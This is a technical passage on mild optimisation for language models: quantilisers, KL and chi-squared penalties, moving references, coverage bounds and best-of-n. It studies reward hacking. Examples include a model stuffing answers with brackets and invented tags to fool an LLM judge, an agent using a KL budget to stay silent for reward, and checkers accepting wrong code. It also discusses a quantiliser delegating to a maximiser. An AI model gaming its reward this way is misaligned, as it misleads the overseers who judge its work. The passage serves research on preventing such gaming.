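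Language models are obvious candidates for the trusted distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a model to describe how a good person would carry out a task, sampling several descriptions and returning the highest-scoring one. It acknowledges that the model might instead imitate a bad person who believes they are good. The training data also contains a lot of fiction, in which people often do things that would be disastrous in real life.

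Testing for rare harm takes many samples. As a rule of thumb, if N random samples contain no harmful ones, a designer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N. To keep harm below one in 10,000 with q = 0.01, the reference's rate has to be below one in a million. Establishing that would take about three million samples with no harmful ones among them. Someone would also have to judge correctly whether each sample is harmful, and designers use proxies because judging outputs is hard.

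But the limit is a worst case. If harm is unrelated to the proxy score, a quantiliser does no more harm on average than the reference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the intuition that finding a way to cheat takes more optimisation pressure than finding the behaviour the designer wants, which is the idea behind mild optimisation. This is true in the three-output example, where the useful output is about a thousand times as likely as the disaster. It is less plausible for the step grader that gave perfect scores to a single introductory sentence. If a weak language model writes such sentences more often than it solves competition problems, even mild selection will mostly find the sentences.

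### Many choices in a row

Taylor's theorem covers a single choice, and quantilising each step of a plan separately can remove most of the protection. Suppose a human trader sells heavily on one day in ten, and heavy selling always has the highest proxy score. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh each day will sell heavily every day. The trader often sells heavily on a single day, but if the trader's days are independent, ten such days in a row would happen in only one of every ten billion ten-day periods, and they might well crash the market.

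Quantilising each of T choices separately can make a whole sequence up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as under the reference distribution. If a language model quantilised each token with q = 0.5, a 100-token answer could become up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. Expected harm is still at most 1/q times the reference's if the harms of the separate steps add up and no step changes the situation for the next. It can exceed that bound when harm depends on a combination of steps.

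One solution is to quantilise once, over whole plans, much as best-of-n does when it ranks complete answers instead of single tokens. Another is to keep choosing step by step, but with a much milder setting. For a tenfold limit over ten steps, each step's factor can be only 10^(1/10), or about 1.26, which means discarding just the lowest-scoring 21% of the reference distribution at each step. Neither method is practical for an agent that makes millions of linked decisions, because whole plans become too long to sample and the selection at each step becomes negligible.

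The essay *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends quantilising to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and its action in each state determines how likely each next state is. The unknown harm becomes an unknown penalty that the agent can incur in any state. The essay shows how to calculate the best policy in polynomial time, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

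*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) avoids the problem of repeated choices in a simpler setting, where the agent can stay in any state. Some states show a false reward. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. If 1% of states show a false reward, the method sets the cut-off at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When true rewards are spread evenly over that scale, about a tenth of the states really are that good, so at most about one in ten of the states the agent picks from has a false reward. Its average true reward is then at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. However, the agent has to visit every state first, which would be unacceptable if any of them were dangerous.

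### How much a quantiliser can achieve

A quantiliser can't do much better than its reference's best outputs. If human researchers would find a particular cure once in a trillion attempts, a quantiliser would need a q of about one in a trillion to find it reliably, and its guarantee would then be meaningless. Training a new reference on the quantiliser's outputs and quantilising again doesn't avoid this, because the factors multiply, so two rounds with q = 0.1 have the same hundredfold limit as one round with q = 0.01.

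This restriction follows from the theorem. A quantiliser has the highest expected proxy score of any policy with the same blanket guarantee, so a designer who wants a higher score has to weaken the guarantee or learn something about the harm. The restriction matters less when consistently good work is enough. For example, an assistant that always performed as well as an expert does on their best day in a hundred would be very useful.

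One critic argued that quantilisers add nothing to the older idea of limiting how much an AI can output. The best of about 1/q random strategies is roughly as good as a typical strategy from the top fraction q, and specifying which one takes log₂(1/q) bits. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 is therefore about as powerful as a maximiser that can choose only ten bits. The critic added that MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's outputs and found it unsatisfactory.

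The arithmetic is right to within a few bits, but it ignores the reference distribution. Ten bits can pick out one of about a thousand plans that careful people might make, or one of about a thousand short computer programs, and the programs could be far more dangerous. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the related point that limiting the length of a prompt does not limit its effects, because a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially. The critic's objection therefore holds for a quantiliser whose reference distribution is random over all short strategies, but not for one whose reference distribution is trustworthy.

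A quantiliser might also hand its task to a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilising agent has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantiliser will rarely delegate to a maximiser if doing so is very improbable under its reference distribution. This is an advantage over an agent that accepts any action with a good enough score, since building a maximiser is an effective way to get a good score. But the answer depends on whom the reference imitates, because a reference learned from people who routinely give their work to software agents would make such delegation fairly likely.

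## Penalising distance from a reference model

A quantiliser limits how many times likelier any output can become. Developers of language models mostly use a softer restraint, and train the policy to maximise its average proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − b·KL(π ‖ ref).

The number b sets how strongly the objective penalises distance from the reference. At b = 2, moving one nat further away improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than two points. If b is very large, the policy stays at the reference, and as b approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser of the score.

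### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximises J has an exact formula:

π*(y) = ref(y)·e^(r(y)/b) / Z, where Z = Σ ref(y)·e^(r(y)/b).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of the formula and solve it for the score:

r(y) = b·log( π*(y)/ref(y) ) + b·log Z.

Substituting this into J(π) cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

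J(π) = b·log Z − b·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. Under π*, each additional b points of score makes an output e times more likely relative to the others. If one output is a million times rarer than another under the reference, the two become equally likely under π* when the rarer one scores 13.8·b points higher.

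*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and e^(r(y)/b) as the evidence. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and b = 1. Then e^r is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference's texts given that they are inoffensive. A smaller b gives the evidence more weight. At b = 0.5, the formula squares each probability, as if two independent judges had both approved the text.

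Without a penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring text, even if the score perfectly reflects what people want. Conditioning keeps much of the reference's variety. But Bayes' rule takes the evidence as given, so if the reward model wrongly gives a text a high score, conditioning on that score makes the text more common. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on how to choose b.

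### What the penalty does to a rare disaster

The three-output example from the previous section shows how much that choice matters. The useless output has a proxy score and a true value of 0, the useful one has 1 for both, and the disaster has a proxy score of 10 but a true value of −100.

| Policy | Chance of disaster | Chance of useful output | Average proxy score | Average true value | KL from reference (nats) |
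|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Penalty, b = 5 | 0.07% | 11.9% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Penalty, b = 2 | 1.4% | 15.3% | 0.29 | −1.2 | 0.07 |
| Penalty, b = 1 | 65% | 8.0% | 6.6 | −65 | 5.4 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.01 | 0.90 | 2.3 |

At b = 2 the policy is only 0.07 nats from the reference, yet the disaster is 137 times as likely as before. The quantiliser is more than 30 times as far from the reference, but it makes the disaster only ten times as likely.

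KL divergence allows this because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm of 137 is about 4.9, and the disaster's weight in the average is only 1.4%, so the jump adds less than 0.07 nats. A chi-squared penalty averages the ratio itself, so it penalises such jumps much more heavily. Under a KL penalty, only the range of scores limits how much more likely an output can become. The limit is a factor of e^(R/b), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest score. At b = 1 that is 22,000 here, and a Bradley-Terry reward model has no fixed range of scores.

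In this example, no value of b helps. Light optimisation changes the average true value in proportion to its covariance with the proxy, which is slightly negative here because the disaster's true value and proxy score are both so extreme. Capping the scores at 1 would solve the problem. The probabilities of the disaster and the useful output would then always grow by the same factor, and the policy would approach the quantiliser in the last row as b fell towards zero.

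### Applying the penalty during training

The log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the penalty at token t as

b·( log π(yₜ | earlier text) − log ref(yₜ | earlier text) ).

The reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at every token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 60% and the reference gives it 20%, the penalty for that token is b·log 3, or about 1.1·b. The penalty becomes a bonus when the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference does, but the average penalty, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is never negative.

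Training needs a copy of the reference to calculate the second term, and the estimate of the distance can be slightly wrong, often because the sampled tokens come from a slightly older version of the policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reweights these tokens by the ratio of their new to old probabilities, which removes a systematic error from the estimate and helps training converge. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that even a well-implemented penalty may have little advantage over stopping training early at the same distance, citing the same kind of evidence that Gao and colleagues reported.

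### Heavy-tailed scores

The formula for the best policy works only if Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−sx) for every positive s. If the reference's proxy scores have such a tail, Z is infinite for every b. No policy is then best, because for any policy, another has a higher penalised score.

They prove that a policy can then reach any average score while staying as close to the reference as one likes. The proof picks a high score t and raises the chance of exceeding it to c/t. The outputs above t are worth at least t points each, so the average rises by about c points or more. If the reference exceeds t with probability F(t), the cost in KL divergence is roughly

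(c/t) · log( (c/t) / F(t) ).

This table gives the distance from the reference, in nats, needed to gain at least about 10 points in this way. The three columns on the right are for different distributions of the reference's scores.

| Score t | New chance of exceeding t | Power law (chance of exceeding x is x^−3) | Exponential (average 1) | Normal (standard deviation 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 500 |
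| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 | 5,000,000 |

Under the power law, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the penalty falls towards zero. The policy in the bottom row behaves like the reference in all but one answer in 100,000, and that answer scores so high that it raises the average by 10 points.

Such a policy gains almost no true value if the true value is light-tailed. By the limit derived earlier, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can change the average of a normally distributed true value by at most 0.024 standard deviations. The proxy score can therefore rise without limit while the true value barely changes. If the true value is also heavy-tailed, a small divergence limits neither the proxy score nor the true value.

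Independent, light-tailed error is much less dangerous. Suppose the proxy is V + X, where the true value V and the error X are independent. Since e^((V+X)/b) equals e^(V/b) times e^(X/b), the best policy reweights the two separately, and V ends up with exactly the distribution it would have if the proxy contained no error. If V is normal, its average rises by Var(V)/b, which grows without limit as b falls. The error wastes some of the distance, because the policy also moves towards outputs with a high X, but it does no harm. (The calculation still needs a finite Z. Normal errors satisfy this at every b, while exponential errors do so only if b is large enough.)

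Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret because they included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

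Random samples reveal little about extremes, so the team also searched for high-scoring strings with an algorithm designed for attacks on chatbots. The best string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Llama's probability of writing it was about e^−1340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time and otherwise wrote like Llama would be 13.4 nats from Llama, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. Best-of-n could raise the average score far more at the same distance.

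The team found no low-penalty exploit in these two models, but searched only a tiny part of a space with more than 10^2000 strings. Light-tailed scores also don't strictly imply light-tailed errors, although the team thinks exceptions are unusual.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because a learned model's errors probably depend on what it is scoring. Kwa and colleagues show that weaker assumptions are not enough. In one of their examples, the true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every value of V, with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Every tail is light and the proxy is unbiased. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from the candidates with noisy scores, so the average true value levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but strong selection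 still favours noisy candidates with V close to 1.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that some form of dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, even though open reward models look light-tailed.

It is also unclear whether training would find the policies in the theorem. Reinforcement learning learns from outputs that the policy samples, and the policy would never sample a string with a probability of e^−1340 unless partial versions of it also scored well. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed b, the proxy score and the distance would more likely both keep growing, and true value might grow too. They are more worried about training methods that hold the distance at a target. Once the average score is high, a policy trained this way can trade the quality of its ordinary answers for more extreme exploits. A bounded reward rules out the infinite version of the problem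 but can create another error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### A learned reference can differ from the people it imitates

In practice, the reference is a model trained to imitate people, not the trusted distribution assumed so far. Staying close to the model therefore doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour.

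Suppose the imitator matches people except that it gives a probability of 1% to an action they never take. The divergence of the people from the imitator is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Training minimises this divergence, so the imitator scores very well. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

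*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable agent could exploit this gap systematically. The paper considers an ideal imitator that entertains every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those that take fewer bits to write down. Any such hypothesis has a variant which adds that, once event E has happened, people do whatever gets the highest score. If E has never happened, the variant fits the data as well as the original, so the imitator can't rule it out. It can only give the variant less weight, because the added clause takes more bits.

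If the clause takes 29 bits, the second version has at least 1/2^29 of the first version's weight, or about one part in 540 million. An agent can therefore wait for E and then maximise its score while diverging from the imitator by at most 29 bits (about 20 nats) in total, however long it acts. The clause is short if the score and E are both simple to describe, and "add up all the rewards" is a very simple score.

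More training data barely helps. The amount of data affects the proof only through the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened. This complexity increases as the data grow, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it does so more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

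Their experiment used Mixtral, a general-purpose language model, as the reference. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the agent earned more reward the more positive another model rated the student's replies. An ordinary penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. The team therefore designed a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over each 256-token conversation.

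With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. After a few silent turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, its behaviour changed in similar ways, but it succeeded less often. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's conversations above those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time, and above those of the 20-nat agents 89%.

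A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent diverged more from real teachers than from Mixtral. They also found that longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of silent turns, even though the budget per token was smaller. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

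The experiment supports only part of the theory. In it, an agent used a small budget to switch an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. This doesn't establish that strategies with near-maximal reward are generally simple, and Mixtral is not the ideal imitator that the theorem assumes. Silence may also have been unusually easy to reach, since Yoshida and colleagues found that an untuned language model's most probable answer is often empty.

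As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives. If three hypotheses give an action 20%, 5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to take an action. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of human behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and a policy tied so closely to human behaviour might give up much of what a superhuman system could do.

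### Which recipes keep the penalty

Recipes that train against a learned reward model typically still include a KL penalty. Those that use automatic checkers for mathematics and code vary more. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 omit the penalty, while Kimi K2's keeps it to stabilise training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes adjusting the penalty's strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics.

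Developers drop the penalty for several reasons. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the argument that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning, which may need to differ greatly from the reference model's usual output. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because the policy and a reference model together did not fit in the memory of the two graphics processors used for training.

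Ackermann and colleagues compared the options directly. They trained small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with either a rule-based checker or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
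| Rule-based checker | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the checker, the penalty brought no benefit and slowed the smaller model down. With the judge, the larger model trained without a penalty lost almost all its ability, although the judge could see the correct answer to every problem. In the smaller model, the team saw how such cheating worked: it filled its answers with brackets and invented tags that confused the judge. They did not tune the strength of the penalty for these runs, so a better setting might have narrowed its disadvantage with the checker. (Their own alternative, gradient regularisation, did better than either option in all four cases.)

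Checkers can also accept wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies how this affects training. Suppose training raises the share of answers accepted from 50% to 70%, while the share of those that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward goes up, but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%. The paper reports this kind of decline in a language model and in simpler simulations.

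In theory, a penalty prevents this decline. If every accepted answer scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0, the best penalised policy multiplies the probability of all accepted answers to a prompt by the same factor, so wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers as under the reference, whatever b is. As b falls towards zero, the policy approaches the reference with the rejected answers filtered out. Without a penalty, any mixture of accepted answers gets full reward, even one made up entirely of wrong answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* treats choosing among these equally rewarded policies as the penalty's main contribution.

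Real training changes shared parameters step by step and may never reach that optimum. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The training record would be the same if the right and wrong accepted answers were swapped, so an update that helps in one case does harm in the other. This also applies to a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves but does not distinguish correct accepted answers from wrong ones.

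### Moving the reference

Some recipes keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 recipe that does this when the reward stops improving, so that the penalty does not grow to outweigh the reward. Other recipes move the reference much more often. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains some models from scratch, so it has no trusted reference for them. The penalty in its comparison method instead measures the distance from the policy that generated the latest batch of data. Without this penalty, training collapsed when rewards were sparse. It limits the size of each step but does not constrain where the policy ends up after many steps.

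Resetting the reference also weakens the original guarantee by an amount that is easy to calculate. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every stage multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/b) again. After k stages the policy is proportional to

ref(y)·e^(k·r(y)/b),

which is the optimum for a single stage with a penalty of b/k. In the three-output example, one stage at b = 2 gives a 1.4% chance of disaster. Resetting the reference and training again at b = 2 gives the b = 1 policy, with a 65% chance. The second stage moves only 2.2 nats from its own reference, but the policy ends up 5.4 nats from the original. With enough resets, the policy approaches a maximiser. Only outputs that were impossible under the original reference are sure to stay impossible, and a language model gives almost no output a probability of exactly zero.

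Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can work better than a weaker penalty, although this calculation implies they should not. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold reward model to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets every 200 steps raised the share of comparisons won from 62% to 78%. Two of the three other models also improved, by 8 to 16 percentage points, and the third was unchanged. No fixed penalty they tried on the Pythia model matched the resets. Lowering b on the same schedule without moving the reference helped, but less.

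The proxy scores with and without resets were about as similar as the formula predicts, so the difference came from which high-scoring summaries training found. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to resets, which they say steer training towards regions where small changes to the policy barely affect the score and the reward model is more accurate. The advantage may not be general, because when they trained models to follow instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, resets did slightly better than an ordinary penalty at one model size and worse at two others.

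A reset also gives the reward model no new information. Gao and colleagues predicted that several short stages should beat one long one, but they assumed that fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs would be collected before each stage. A designer who moves the reference without collecting new comparisons can still measure the divergence from the original model and stop at a fixed total. This restores a limit on the overall distance but gives up some of the freedom that the resets provided.

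## How well the reference must cover what is chosen

To judge how wrong the proxy might be about a policy's outputs, a designer needs to know the coverage, meaning how well the reference represents those outputs. If the coverage is good, a proxy that is accurate under the reference stays fairly accurate after optimisation. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, but it doesn't measure how wrong the proxy might be.

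### Limiting the error after optimisation

Let d(y) be the size of the proxy's error on output y, and let e² be the average of d² under the reference, so that e is the root-mean-square error. The average error under a policy π is then

Σ π(y)·d(y) = Σ ref(y)·(π(y)/ref(y))·d(y) ≤ √(C·e²), where C = Σ π(y)·(π(y)/ref(y)).

The inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two factors' root-mean-squares. C is the average, over the policy's outputs, of how many times more likely each output is under the policy than under the reference, so a high C means the reference covers those outputs poorly.

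If e is 0.1 and C is 100, the average error can be as large as 1, so a proxy on a scale from 0 to 1 could be completely wrong. For example, suppose a proxy is wrong by 1 on 1% of the reference's outputs and right on the rest. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1, but a policy that samples only from that 1% has C = 100 and an average error of 1.

C equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (π/ref − 1)² under the reference. (Some papers halve this divergence.) KL divergence is never larger than log C, so it is low whenever C is low, but C can still be high when KL divergence is low. A quantiliser has C = 1/q. For best-of-n with a smooth ranking, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2 for large n.

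The table applies the bound to the three-output example from the previous two sections. In that example, the proxy is wrong only about the disaster, by 110 points, so e is 1.1.

| Policy | KL (nats) | C | Largest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty, b = 2 | 0.07 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| KL penalty, b = 1 | 5.4 | 4,300 | 72 | 72 |
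| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.11 |

At b = 2, the disaster has only 1.4% of the policy's probability but accounts for 1.9 of the 2.9 points of C.

The bound depends on the true value of e, which includes errors too rare for a test to find. In the earlier example of a reward model that is 10 points too high on one response in 100,000, e is about 0.03. Best-of-60,000 has a C of about 30,000, so the bound allows an average error of up to 5.5 points. The actual average is 4.5. But an ordinary test would probably miss the error, and the designer could wrongly conclude that any amount of optimisation was safe. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, e² is infinite and the bound gives no limit.

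### Replacing the KL penalty

The bound suggests penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. If the objective is the average proxy score minus b/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best policy is

π(y) = ref(y)·max(0, (r(y) − λ)/b),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output's probability now grows in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the three-output example at b = 1, the KL penalty makes the disaster about 6,500 times as likely as under the reference, and the chi-squared penalty makes it 11 times as likely.

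That limits the damage but doesn't make the proxy useful. The average true value at b = 1 is 0.08, slightly below the reference's 0.09. As with the KL penalty, no other setting of b beats the reference, because the proxy's covariance with the true value is negative here.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the penalty makes a difference. A reference model chooses a safe action, worth 0.5, half the time. It chooses each of two rare actions once in 2,000 attempts on average, and the remaining actions are worth nothing. One rare action is worth 1 and the other 0, but the designer does not know which is which. If the designer collects 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare action appears in the data. The fitted reward model may then favour the wrong one.

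A KL penalty works badly here at every strength. The policy often takes the worthless rare action if the penalty is weak, and often takes the other worthless actions, as the reference does, if it is strong. At the best strength, the average value is 0.47. A well-chosen chi-squared penalty raises the average to 0.499, because the policy can drop the other worthless actions entirely while taking the rare one only 0.2% of the time.

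Huang and colleagues built this into a training method called χPO. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons, using b·log(π/ref) as each response's score instead of a separate reward model. χPO replaces the logarithm of the ratio π/ref with the ratio plus its logarithm. Raising a response's score by one point multiplies the ratio by exp(1/b) in DPO, but adds at most 1/b to it in χPO.

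They tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to a baseline.

| Penalty strength b | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, and the difference there is well within the margin of error. χPO suffers much less than DPO from a weak penalty or too much training, but it did not produce clearly better summaries than well-tuned DPO. The theoretical guarantee is loose, because it contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the true scores. For a range of five points, that factor is about 22,000.

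### Why best-of-n gets worse

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply the same ideas to choosing among sampled answers without further training. They measure a method's regret, which is how far its average true value falls below that of a good comparison policy. They prove that no method can guarantee regret below about a quarter of √(C·e²), where C is now the coverage of the comparison policy.

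Some regret is unavoidable. For example, suppose the reference gives each of two answers 1% of the time. One of them is worth 1, every other answer is worth 0, and the reward model scores everything 0. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1. A policy that always gives the good answer has C = 100, but the scores are the same whichever of the two answers is good. Any method's average value is therefore at most 0.5 in at least one of the two cases.

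For best-of-n, with true values between 0 and 1, the regret is at most about

C/n + √(n·e²),

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer as good as the comparison policy's. The second term rises, because a larger sample also contains more answers that the proxy overrates. With e = 0.01 and C = 10, the sum is lowest at about n = 160, where it is 0.19. At n = 8,192 it is 0.91.

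Even at the best n, this is well above √(C·e²), which is 0.03 here. Huang and colleagues prove that a tighter calculation would not remove this weakness. In the worst cases, best-of-n's regret shrinks only in proportion to e^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error to a thousandth cuts regret to a hundredth rather than a thousandth. This happens because a single setting, n, controls both terms.

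Best-of-n does much better if the comparison policy never makes any answer much more than C times as likely as the reference does. With a well-chosen n, its regret is then close to the minimum. Sriraman and Block also show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal if success means beating the comparison policy's answers as often as possible, instead of having a high average value. It can still exploit errors when n is too large.

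### Pessimism when choosing an answer

Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples from the chi-squared policy without training it:

1. Draw N answers from the reference and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights max(0, (r − λ)/b) average 1 over these answers.
3. Draw answers again and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.

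Suppose five answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and b is 0.2. Then λ is 0.47, the two lowest-scoring answers get a weight of zero, and the method chooses the other three 13%, 33% and 53% of the time. Best-of-5 would always return the highest-scoring one. The optimisation pressure here depends on b, and drawing more answers does not increase it, as in Sriraman and Block's method.

The guarantee follows from the coverage bound. Write C₀ for the coverage of the comparison policy and C for that of the chosen policy. The proxy can underrate the comparison policy by at most e·√C₀ and overrate the chosen one by at most e·√C. Since the chosen policy has the highest average score after a penalty of b·C/2, its regret is at most

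e·√C₀ + b·C₀/2 + (e·√C − b·C/2).

The bracket is at most e²/(2b) for any C. The penalty grows faster than the possible error, so the policy cannot gain by moving into regions where the proxy might be very wrong. With b = e/√C₀, the total is 2·√(C₀·e²), which is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. This approach is called pessimism because the objective subtracts an allowance for error from each policy's predicted score. The reference only has to cover the good policy well, not every policy the search might consider.

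A designer who doesn't know e or C₀ can't calculate the best b, but the method is still practical to run. The number of draws it needs is roughly proportional to R/b, where R is the range of scores. Sampling from the KL-penalised policy in the same way can take exp(R/b) draws. For R/b = 10, before logarithmic factors, the method needs about ten draws, while the KL-penalised policy can need about 22,000.

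The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 8,192 draws per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the language model's ordinary answers, for four reward models ordered from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
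| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| Armo-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n made both language models worse, and pessimism prevented this. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n did about as well as pessimism on Phi-3-Mini and clearly better on Mistral-7B. The comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best b for each case but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They found that best-of-n performs similarly to pessimism when n is well chosen.

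They suggest that the advantage of pessimism doesn't show on right-or-wrong questions. If the reference answers correctly with probability p, a policy that samples only from the reference's correct answers makes each of them 1/p times as likely. No answer's ratio is then larger than C, and best-of-n is close to optimal in that case. They expect pessimism to help more when the quality of a whole proof matters, but they have not tested this.

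### Good outputs that the reference rarely produces

Coverage also limits how much a cautious method can achieve. If the reference gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts, a policy that always gives it has C = 1,000,000. To keep the possible error below 0.1, the proxy's root-mean-square error must be below 0.0001. A reward model that accurate is unlikely, so the designer has to accept a large risk of error or give up the answer. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes good coverage of high-reward responses as a precondition for this family of methods.

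One solution is to train the reference to produce good answers more often, or to put examples in its prompt. This lowers C for the answers the designer wants. But e is an average over the reference's outputs, so the designer has to measure the proxy's error again under the new reference.

Coverage matters even more when no single score can represent people's preferences, as when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A natural goal is then to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper proves that covering such a policy is not enough, because showing that it is unbeaten also requires data on its rivals. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) extends best-of-n to such preferences, with a guarantee that worsens in proportion to both the preference model's error and a measure of how poor the coverage is.

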